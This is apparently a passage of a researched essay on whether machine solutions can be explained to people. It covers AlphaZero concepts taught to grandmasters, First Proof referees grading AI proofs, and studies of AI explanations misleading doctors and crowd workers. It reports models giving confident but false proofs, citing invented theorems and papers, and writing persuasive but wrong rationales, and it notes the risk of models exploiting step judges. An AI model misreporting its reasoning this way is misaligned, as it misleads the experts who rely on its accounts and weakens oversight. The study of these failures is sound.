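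The researchers added comparisons with worse continuations that branched off a move or two later. They ignored pairs in which AlphaZero had rated the two continuations about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They never specified which ideas the method should look for.

One of the layers they searched has 16,384 activations. With so many weights to adjust, a vector can satisfy a few dozen conditions by chance, so finding one is poor evidence of a real concept. The researchers expected many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to fit only a single position, and they needed ways to discard these.

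### Choosing concepts that are new and teachable

Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version's Elo chess rating was 75 points higher, which means it should score about 61% against the weaker one. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice is probably one AlphaZero learned late in its training.

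For each candidate concept, the researchers collected other positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen continuation at every step. They used these positions to teach the concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move less than 20% of the time. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned a concept faster from its own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student could reach a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Keeping only the teachable concepts removed 97.6% of the candidates.

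Students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The selected positions were apparently good chess lessons in general, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with the concept they were supposed to share.

The remaining filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted from each collection a set of basic patterns of activation. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of these patterns:

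novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

If the error is 0.6 with the human patterns and 0.4 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.2. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a lower error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

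AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent patterns in the same layer of 16,384 activations, and the human games had 7,857. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that human games do not. But the measurement only compares the two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get to play it, or may avoid it because it is hard to handle under time pressure.

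### Teaching four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, all of them holders or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
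3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers never named or described the concepts and did not reveal which puzzles belonged together. They wanted to avoid errors that a verbal explanation might introduce.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
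| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One of the concepts was to provoke a weakness that a later plan could exploit. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it attacked a knight and invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

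A chess player can follow this explanation because it uses ideas she already has, such as weaknesses and king safety. But Schut and colleagues wrote it themselves, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture the full depth of the concept and that it may not be clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. The grandmasters called some of the moves "very nice" and "not natural". These comments show that they appreciated the moves, but are weaker evidence that they grasped a shared idea.

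### How far to trust the scores

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85. The standard error looks too small. Even if the changes were as similar as the published counts allow, there would be five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three concepts with no change and two losses of one. The standard deviation is then about 1.14, and the standard error is

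1.14 ÷ √13 ≈ 0.32

The average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero. But this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people. If a grandmaster were as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

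A larger study with the same design would still lack a control group. The grandmasters may simply have noticed in the second phase that the answers were often strange, quiet moves, and then looked for such moves in the third. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. That is plausible, though these players had just missed three quarters of the moves. The test of the student networks was stricter, because the researchers compared them with networks trained on random positions.

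A separate control group would be hard to recruit because so few people play at this level. The researchers could instead have taught each grandmaster two of four concepts and tested them on all four. If a grandmaster's scores rose only on the concepts they had studied, general practice or a taste for strange moves would not explain the improvement. If the scores rose equally on all four, the grandmaster would probably have learned something useful about playing like AlphaZero, but not the particular concepts.

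Even a clear success would not quite meet Michie's standard. The grandmasters would perform better after studying what the machine had learned, but nobody would have stated it in words or symbols. AlphaZero's account, if it counts as one, is the choice of examples. This may be enough for a chess player who learns well from puzzles. A doctor who learned to recognise a condition this way might diagnose it more often but be unable to justify the diagnosis to a colleague.

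### Solutions with no description of human size

The usual objection to Michie's programme is that some good solutions may be too complicated for any person to think with. Michie took this objection seriously. In a lecture after the world computer-chess championship, he discussed machine strategies that may not be explainable and limits on which solutions people can grasp (Michie, 1989).

A counting argument shows why such solutions might exist. If a table has 4 million entries and each is one of two moves, there are 2^4,000,000 possible tables. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, holds 24,000 bits, so there are only about 2^24,000 different pages. Nearly all the tables therefore have no description that fits on a page.

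Thompson's table is atypical of that collection, because the rules of chess determine every entry. "Follow the rules and search to the end" describes it in one line, but a person can't carry out that search. The objection should therefore be that some tasks have no description that is both short enough to learn and quick enough to use. The counting argument then supports few conclusions about any particular task.

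Evidence from chess networks is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's activations, although it never saw a human game. This suggests that people and machines sometimes arrive at the same useful ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network, which plays at grandmaster level. It reports that human concepts such as control of the centre could be identified with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, which it describes as drifting towards "alien representations".

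Experts may still be able to learn an unfamiliar representation. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, and the grandmasters may have learned some of them. A familiar representation doesn't guarantee that the whole solution is understandable, because the network may depend on much else. A researcher could test this by giving a small program only the scores for the human concepts, without the position, and having it choose between AlphaZero's move and a plausible alternative. The better it chose, the more of AlphaZero's skill those concepts would account for, and the less would depend on something they miss.

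A researcher can show that a task has a human window by finding just one description that works. She would teach it to experts and compare them, on new cases, with similar experts who had spent the same time studying the system's answers without it. Showing that there is no window is much harder, because a failed attempt, such as the masters' at Toronto, may mean only that nobody has found the right concepts yet. To be certain, she would have to rule out every description short enough to learn, and there are far too many possible pages of 3,000 characters to try them all.

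She can still collect evidence, for example by having several learning methods find the best sets they can of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rules, and measuring how well each set performs. If 100 rules do nearly as well as 10,000, an expert may be able to learn the solution. If every method needs thousands of rules to perform acceptably, there is probably no rule set that is both good enough and small enough to learn, at least with the concepts available to those methods. That conclusion would always be provisional, because a new concept could replace hundreds of rules with one.

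The result also depends on how good the solution has to be. Thompson's table gives the best move in every position, but a player with the queen only has to win. A method that took ten moves longer than necessary would be good enough if it didn't go 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would let the opponent claim a draw. Such a method might be simple enough to teach even if perfect play is not.

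## How often right answers come with wrong reasoning

A language model's answer nearly always comes with reasons, unlike the perfect moves in Thompson's chess table. These reasons can be wrong even when the answer is right. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to grade the reasoning separately from the answer, which takes far more work than checking answers against a key. The most careful attempts come from mathematics, where an expert can usually point to the step that fails.

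### Why a right answer can lack a valid reason

Training on final answers gives a proof and nonsense the same reward if they end in the same answer, so it discourages bad reasoning only to the extent that bad reasoning lowers accuracy. Suppose a model learns to skip a hard step by asserting that the result is well known, and the result is correct 99 times in 100. The model gets about one answer in a hundred wrong by doing this, but the reader never gets a justification for the skipped step.

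Guessing is the simplest case. If a solver reasons soundly to 60 answers on a test of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, about 10 of the guesses will be right. It will score about 70, and about one in seven of its right answers will have no valid reasoning behind it. If it writes a confident explanation for every answer, a grader can't tell from the answer key which right answers were guesses.

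More generally, if a solver reasons soundly to a share s of the answers and guesses the rest from k options, then

lucky share of right answers = (1 − s) ÷ (1 + (k − 1)s)

With four options, this gives:

| Answers reasoned soundly | Score | Right answers that are lucky |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 70% | 14% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |

The same solver's right answers therefore deserve less trust on harder questions. The share of right answers that are lucky also rises if the solver can rule out some options. If it can discard two of the four, it gets 20 of its 40 guesses right and scores 80, so a quarter of its right answers are lucky. Guesses are rarely right on questions that ask for a number, but a solver can still get the right number by unsound reasoning, such as trying a few small cases and assuming the pattern continues.

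### Competition mathematics

By early 2025, reasoning models were doing very well on contests such as AIME, where each answer is a whole number. *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov et al., 2025) tested several of them on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs, and experts marked the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%. Bad reasoning behind right answers explains only part of the difference in scores, because the olympiad is also much harder than AIME.

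IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by grading answers and reasoning on the same questions. It turns olympiad inequalities into short-answer questions. A question might ask for the largest constant C for which a² + b² ≥ C × ab holds for all positive a and b. A solver can try a = b = 1, see that C can't exceed 2, and correctly answer 2 without showing that 2 works for any other values of a and b. Besides checking the answer, IneqMath uses four language-model judges to look for conclusions drawn from special cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and arithmetic errors.

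Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models. When every step had to pass as well as the answer, scores fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and even strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, scored below 10%. This standard is strict because a solution fails if any one judge objects, even to a slip that a teacher would forgive.

Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That contest also requires full proofs, so the model can't have earned such a score by guessing.

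### Diagnoses from images

Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with vision on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. But its rationale was flawed in 35.5% of the cases it got right, most often because it misdescribed the image.

Lucky guesses can't account for most of the right answers that came with flawed reasoning. The questions have five options, so by the formula above, a solver that scored 81.6% through sound reasoning and blind guessing would have guessed only about 6% of its right answers. The model must often have had a better basis for its choice, such as a clue in the wording of the case, and then described the picture incorrectly. Some of the flaws may also have been too small to affect the diagnosis.

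Later work found similar behaviour in the successors to GPT-4 with vision, which is now obsolete. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues removed the images from medical questions and found that leading models, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answer. The models also produced convincing but flawed reasoning. A doctor who reads this reasoning may believe that the scan supports the diagnosis, when the model could have given the same diagnosis without seeing the scan.

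On MedR-Bench, which Qiu and colleagues built in 2025 from 1,453 published patient cases, models had a different weakness, often leaving out critical steps in their reasoning. Given enough test results, they made the right diagnosis in over 85% of the simpler cases, and more than 90% of their reasoning steps were factually correct. But an account that leaves out critical steps can fail to support its conclusion even if almost every statement in it is true.

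### First Proof and the February round

The most thorough tests of models' reasoning come from First Proof, a project that mathematicians started to measure how well AI systems handle research problems. Benchmarks with automatic grading need short final answers, and a model may have seen published problems in training. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) instead posed ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with an unpublished proof of about five pages or less, and they kept the proofs online in encrypted form until the test was over.

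The organisers of First Proof released the questions in early February 2026 and gave everyone about a week to work on them. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in the organisers' own trials, models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. For another problem, a sketch of the proof was in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

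OpenAI entered an unreleased model, and its chief scientist said that six of its ten solutions were very likely correct. Howlett reports that mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit. This removes some of the bad reasoning before the grader sees it, so the results don't measure how often the model reasons badly without human selection.

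Nobody formally graded the February solutions. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, later estimated that AI systems had together solved six to eight of the ten problems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). The organisers had found some solutions nearly impossible to vet (Moskowitz, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*). For the next round, they decided to run the systems themselves and recruit referees.

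### Thirty-nine solutions and thirty referees

In the June round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems. They chose problems that had unpublished proofs of up to eight pages and that several leading models could not solve within half an hour. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three, built by university teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

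Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three experts on each solution. They graded each one as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust another expert to fix it without showing her the correction. The organisers also told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however badly it was written or cited. The top two grades counted as a pass, so a pass means that the reasoning was sound or very nearly so.

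| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because errors on OpenAI's end stopped it from answering one problem. Momus's developers reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run.

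Newspapers mostly reported that seven of the ten problems were solved, but that figure counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems passed. Only 17 of the 39 solutions passed (44%), so a single proof from one system was more likely to fail than pass. The best work was still very good. ProofCouncil's proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation took a different approach from the problem's authors and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than theirs.

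### What the referees found wrong

The referees repeatedly noticed that solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One solution to a problem about matroids, which generalise independence among vectors, was mostly clear and readable. But it replaced the crucial argument with a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works irrelevant to the claim.

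One might expect this from training that rewards final answers, since the hardest step takes the most work to get right and the reward doesn't depend on it. But the referees' reports can't establish the cause, and people also write "it is well known that" when they are stuck.

False or irrelevant citations often took the place of the missing step. Larry Guth of MIT set a geometry problem, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered it using a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's own papers and that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem. The solution's deductions from the invented theorem were correct but trivial.

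The same system made a subtler error on the heat-equation problem, where it cited a result that holds almost everywhere as though it held everywhere. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions as long as a randomly chosen point has zero chance of being one. For example, a result could fail at 1/2 and still hold almost everywhere between 0 and 1, because a number picked at random from that range has no chance of being exactly 1/2. The proof needed the result at every starting point, so it couldn't ignore such exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

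Other solutions had more obvious errors. One began with two inequalities that can't be true in general, because scaling both shapes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Two others tried to prove the opposite of the correct result. Another made up a definition of the property in the question and proved something unrelated to the problem.

Even a sound proof could include a misleading account of its own argument. In ProofCouncil's correct solution to a problem about computability, a referee found a passage on the overall strategy "at best misleading". The technical argument didn't depend on that passage, so the solution passed. A reader who skipped the details and relied on the overview would have misunderstood how the proof worked.

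Several solutions also copied ideas without credit. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a recent proof by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Leaving out the citation deprives the reader of a source she could use to check the proof, though it doesn't make the proof unsound.

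Several of the 19 rejected solutions were presented as incomplete, so the rejections don't all represent confident bad reasoning. ProofCouncil's attempt at Guth's problem, for example, made real progress and included a clear statement that the result was not proved. An admitted gap is much less dangerous than an invented theorem for someone deciding whether to rely on a proof.

### What an answer key would have missed

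Four of the June problems asked for a verdict, such as whether a certain object exists, as well as a proof. Going by the editors' summaries, 12 of the 16 solutions to these problems argued for the right verdict, two argued for the wrong one, and two explicitly left the question unsettled. Four of the 12 with the right verdict, or a third, had proofs that failed, but a grader who checked only the verdict would have passed them. The numbers are small and the problems unusually hard, so this fraction isn't an estimate for everyday questions.

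Another problem shows how an answer key can reward the worse solution. Take any set of weights that add up to 1, and keep each weight with probability p. For which values of p is the total kept at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights survive, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

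This is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails. Mathematicians suspect that the property holds for every p up to 1/3, but they can't prove it. The people who posed the problem had proved it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each produced a purported proof of the property for the whole range up to 1/3. Each proof relied on two lemmas, or intermediate results, credited to papers that don't seem to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. ProofCouncil proved the property only for certain fractions, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the referees passed its solution because its results were true and partly new. If the suspected answer is right, a grader who looked only at answers would have preferred the two rejected solutions.

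Some researchers still grade this way because expert referees are scarce. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a test of the Ansatz harness on later First Proof problems, in which a language model compared the harness's results with the published answers. The paper calls these grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews", so they can't be compared with the referees' scores.

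### Whether graders agree on what counts as a flaw

Most disagreements among referees in the June round were about how serious a flaw was. For example, they debated whether ProofCouncil's matroid solution, which contained a claim that its citations did not support, needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The referees thought the claim was probably true. After spending a lot of time on it, they had some ideas for a proof but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. Whether such a gap makes the strategy unsalvageable is a matter of judgement.

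None of the disagreements the editors describe was between a pass and a fail. This is reassuring, but the referees worked in the same building, could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, and sometimes asked the editors where the boundaries were. Referees working alone might have agreed less often.

The referees disagreed more about how well the proofs were written. All four systems solved a problem in topology by finding a counterexample. One referee thought ProofCouncil's version came closest to what a mathematician would write, while others preferred ChatGPT's. Another criticised ChatGPT's for never stating which method of calculation it used. A single score for soundness and clarity would reflect this disagreement. For the next round, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

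### Whether the gap closes as models improve

The third round, in October 2026, used ten problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one query per problem, and ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine. According to First Proof (2026), each solved two more problems than in June, counting Astra as the successor to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Every problem received at least one correct solution. The gain is only approximate because the rounds used different problems, but the reasoning has clearly become more reliable.

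ProofCouncil produced two more correct proofs than the direct test of Astra, but its run cost $1,888 instead of $36, more than 50 times as much. The results depended heavily on the underlying model. The Humanize harness, which used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run, and all its solutions contained major errors.

The organisers introduced negative marks in this round to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a blank counted as 0. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability p of being right can expect

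p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it should submit only if p is more than a half. In the earlier example, the 40 guesses would earn 10 marks and lose 30, and the solver would do better to leave them blank. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, it was correct on three of the other five. That is a success rate of 60%, compared with 70% for Astra, which also scored on problems Siege had declined. Siege spared its readers some wrong proofs, but its decision to submit was not a reliable sign that a proof was right.

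Writing and citation improved less than correctness. First Proof reports that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Seven of ProofCouncil's did, but a third of its solutions still got negative average scores for exposition.

The table of guesses suggests that, on any fixed test, right answers with wrong reasoning should become rarer as models improve. But people tend to give better models harder questions. First Proof does this deliberately by screening out problems that current models solve easily, and a mathematician does much the same when she stops asking about things she can work out herself. She may therefore see about as much bad reasoning as before, in proofs that take longer to check.

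### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

An obvious remedy is to change what training rewards. Process supervision gives a model credit for each step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives credit only for the final answer. In a well-known version that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the estimates together to score a whole solution:

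score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A three-step solution with estimates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 scores about 0.29, even if its answer is right, because one doubtful step lowers the whole score. Using these scores to choose among many attempts at each problem gave the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a scoring model trained only on final answers.

Giving a model feedback on its reasoning steps can improve its reasoning more than its answers. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared this method with feedback on final answers alone, using school word problems. The two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or a model that imitated such feedback. Comparing the methods only by final answers would have missed most of this benefit. The team's best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions with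 correct answers, down from the previous best of 14.0%.

Process supervision is harder to apply to research than to school arithmetic. A step of arithmetic takes a few seconds to check, but the June proofs needed two or three specialists each, and the specialists sometimes couldn't say whether a claimed fact was true. DeepSeek's engineers tried step-by-step rewards while developing R1 and gave them up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and they warned that a model would learn to exploit flaws in any program that judged the steps.

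A step-by-step score can also miss omitted steps. If a proof contains ten true statements and omits the difficult eleventh, each statement may get a high score. A grader has to check whether the conclusion follows from the whole argument. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) takes this approach. One model grades complete proofs and lists their faults, and a second check confirms that the faults are real, so that the grader isn't rewarded for inventing them. The proof-writing model then trains on the resulting grades. DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition that requires full proofs.

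None of this makes an account faithful, since a model may find an answer by one route and earn full marks for a sound proof by another. A grader also can't judge a step that depends on something outside the text. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reasoned validly from its invented theorem, and a referee had to know Guth's paper or look it up to discover that the theorem didn't exist.

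## Whether experts can tell a sound account from a persuasive one

First Proof's referees caught an invented theorem because they had time to look for it and colleagues to consult. Most experts who read an AI system's account have neither. If these experts accept bad accounts as readily as good ones, rebuilding an account for them or putting it in concepts they already use may do little except make the system more persuasive.

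Researchers usually test this by giving people a series of problems and advice from a system that is sometimes wrong. Some people also get an explanation of the advice. A useful explanation should make people accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. If they accept both more often, the explanation has persuaded them without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Average accuracy can hide the difference, because people who copy a system that is usually right will usually be right too.

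### Early experiments with crowd workers

In several early experiments, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the systems in those experiments were more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may have helped only by getting people to copy a more accurate system.

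Bansal's group therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. Crowd workers decided whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who got help saw the system's answer and its confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

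People who saw only the system's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the system alone. On the beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations were better at rejecting wrong answers, perhaps because most of the system's mistakes there were obvious.

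On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations chosen by a person called the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the system's confidence, though the first group was no more accurate. Readers' opinions are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that results like these occur because an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that she can use it to verify the answer. "7 times 13 is 91" meets this standard, but a highlighted phrase in a review doesn't, because the reader has to read the whole review to find out whether the reviewer later changed his mind. Fok and Weld add that most decisions can't be easily verified, whatever explanation comes with them.

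These studies predate most experiments with fluent explanations from language models, and Bansal's participants were not experts. Experts can verify things that crowd workers can't, so explanations may work better for them.

### Wrong answers in an expert's own field

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared doctors with the public in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, of which an image classifier had labelled 10 correctly and 2 incorrectly.

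Some people saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4 with vision. GPT-4 was explaining the classifier's prediction, so its explanations supported whichever label the classifier had given. They rarely mentioned features that weren't there. More often they cited real warning signs, such as asymmetry, that were only partly present or hard to see in the image.

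The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Help given to the public | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the classifier more in both cases. They also produced the biggest average gain, because the classifier was usually right:

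(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7 points

Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation was worth an extra 4.8 points when the classifier was right and cost an extra 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a classifier that was right a fraction a of the time, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever

4.8a > 6.5(1 − a), or a > 0.58

A developer with any reasonably good classifier could therefore report that explanations improve decisions, even though they left people worse off in the cases that needed judgement.

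In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Help from an AI system raised this accuracy by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions hardly changed accuracy, with or without a written explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their training when the system was wrong.

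That may be true, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. The public started at about 70% on a question with two possible answers, so wrong advice could cause a much more visible drop. The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task are a better comparison, and they relied on the system more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

One of the study's measures also needs care. The researchers called participants deferential if they gave no right answers on the cases that the system got wrong. Physicians could meet this definition without deferring to anything, because the cases were hard. If a physician ignores the system, has an 11.5% chance of being right on each case, and sees two cases with wrong predictions, the chance of missing both is

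0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 0.78

So the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with is partly a result of the definition.

Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the bare prediction did. The gains were 17.7 and 25.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations helped them judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any help. A doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient, so this could matter in practice even if her first guess is no better.

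Skin specialists may get more from an explanation than primary care physicians do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone. The improvement was not clearly related to their self-reported experience. This result favours explanations, but it concerns overall accuracy, and the public's results show that overall accuracy can rise for the wrong reason.

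### Wrong reasons for right answers

An expert who agrees with an answer may examine the argument for it less closely than one who disagrees. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations that could be wrong even when the advice was right. They had 136 people with different levels of expertise identify bird species. Wrong explanations and level of expertise both affected how participants relied on the system and how well they did with it, and the researchers warned that explanations could deceive the people they were meant to help. A false explanation is easier to catch in bird identification than in an assessment of a company's prospects, because a reader can check the picture for the markings described.

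In a later study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. The radiologists had practised medicine for an average of 13.6 years. One group worked without help. The others received GPT-4's output, with any mistakes left uncorrected, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

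They then counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice:

| Help given to radiologists | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90% | 81% | 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 91% | 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who read a step-by-step argument rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time, at least as often as when the explanation was correct. The faulty argument evidently didn't make them doubt the answer, but this doesn't prove that they believed the bad reasoning, because some of them would have reached that diagnosis without help. There were also only 20 cases, so each figure for wrong explanations comes from a handful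 of patients.

A wrong explanation of a correct diagnosis may not harm the immediate decision, but it can mislead someone who later uses it for another purpose. A surgeon may plan an operation around a feature that isn't on the scan, or a trainee may learn to look for that feature in the next patient. An expert's approval of an answer therefore doesn't extend to the explanation unless someone asked her to check it separately, as First Proof asked its referees to do.

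### Judgements with nothing to check against

People who screen early proposals for new products or services have much less to check an explanation against than radiologists, who can compare it with a scan, because nobody yet knows which proposals will work. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied 228 people who screened 48 proposals for an innovation challenge at MIT (*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject each proposal, with or without a written explanation.

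According to the paper's abstract, people screened proposals better with either kind of recommendation than they did alone. Explanations made people comply more but didn't improve their decisions beyond what the bare recommendation achieved, and may have led them to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. The consultancy Okoone describes a less favourable result in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (August 2026). It reports that only recommendations without explanations brought people closer to the verdicts of a panel of four experts, and that adding an explanation substantially increased the number of proposals people rejected against the panel's judgement.

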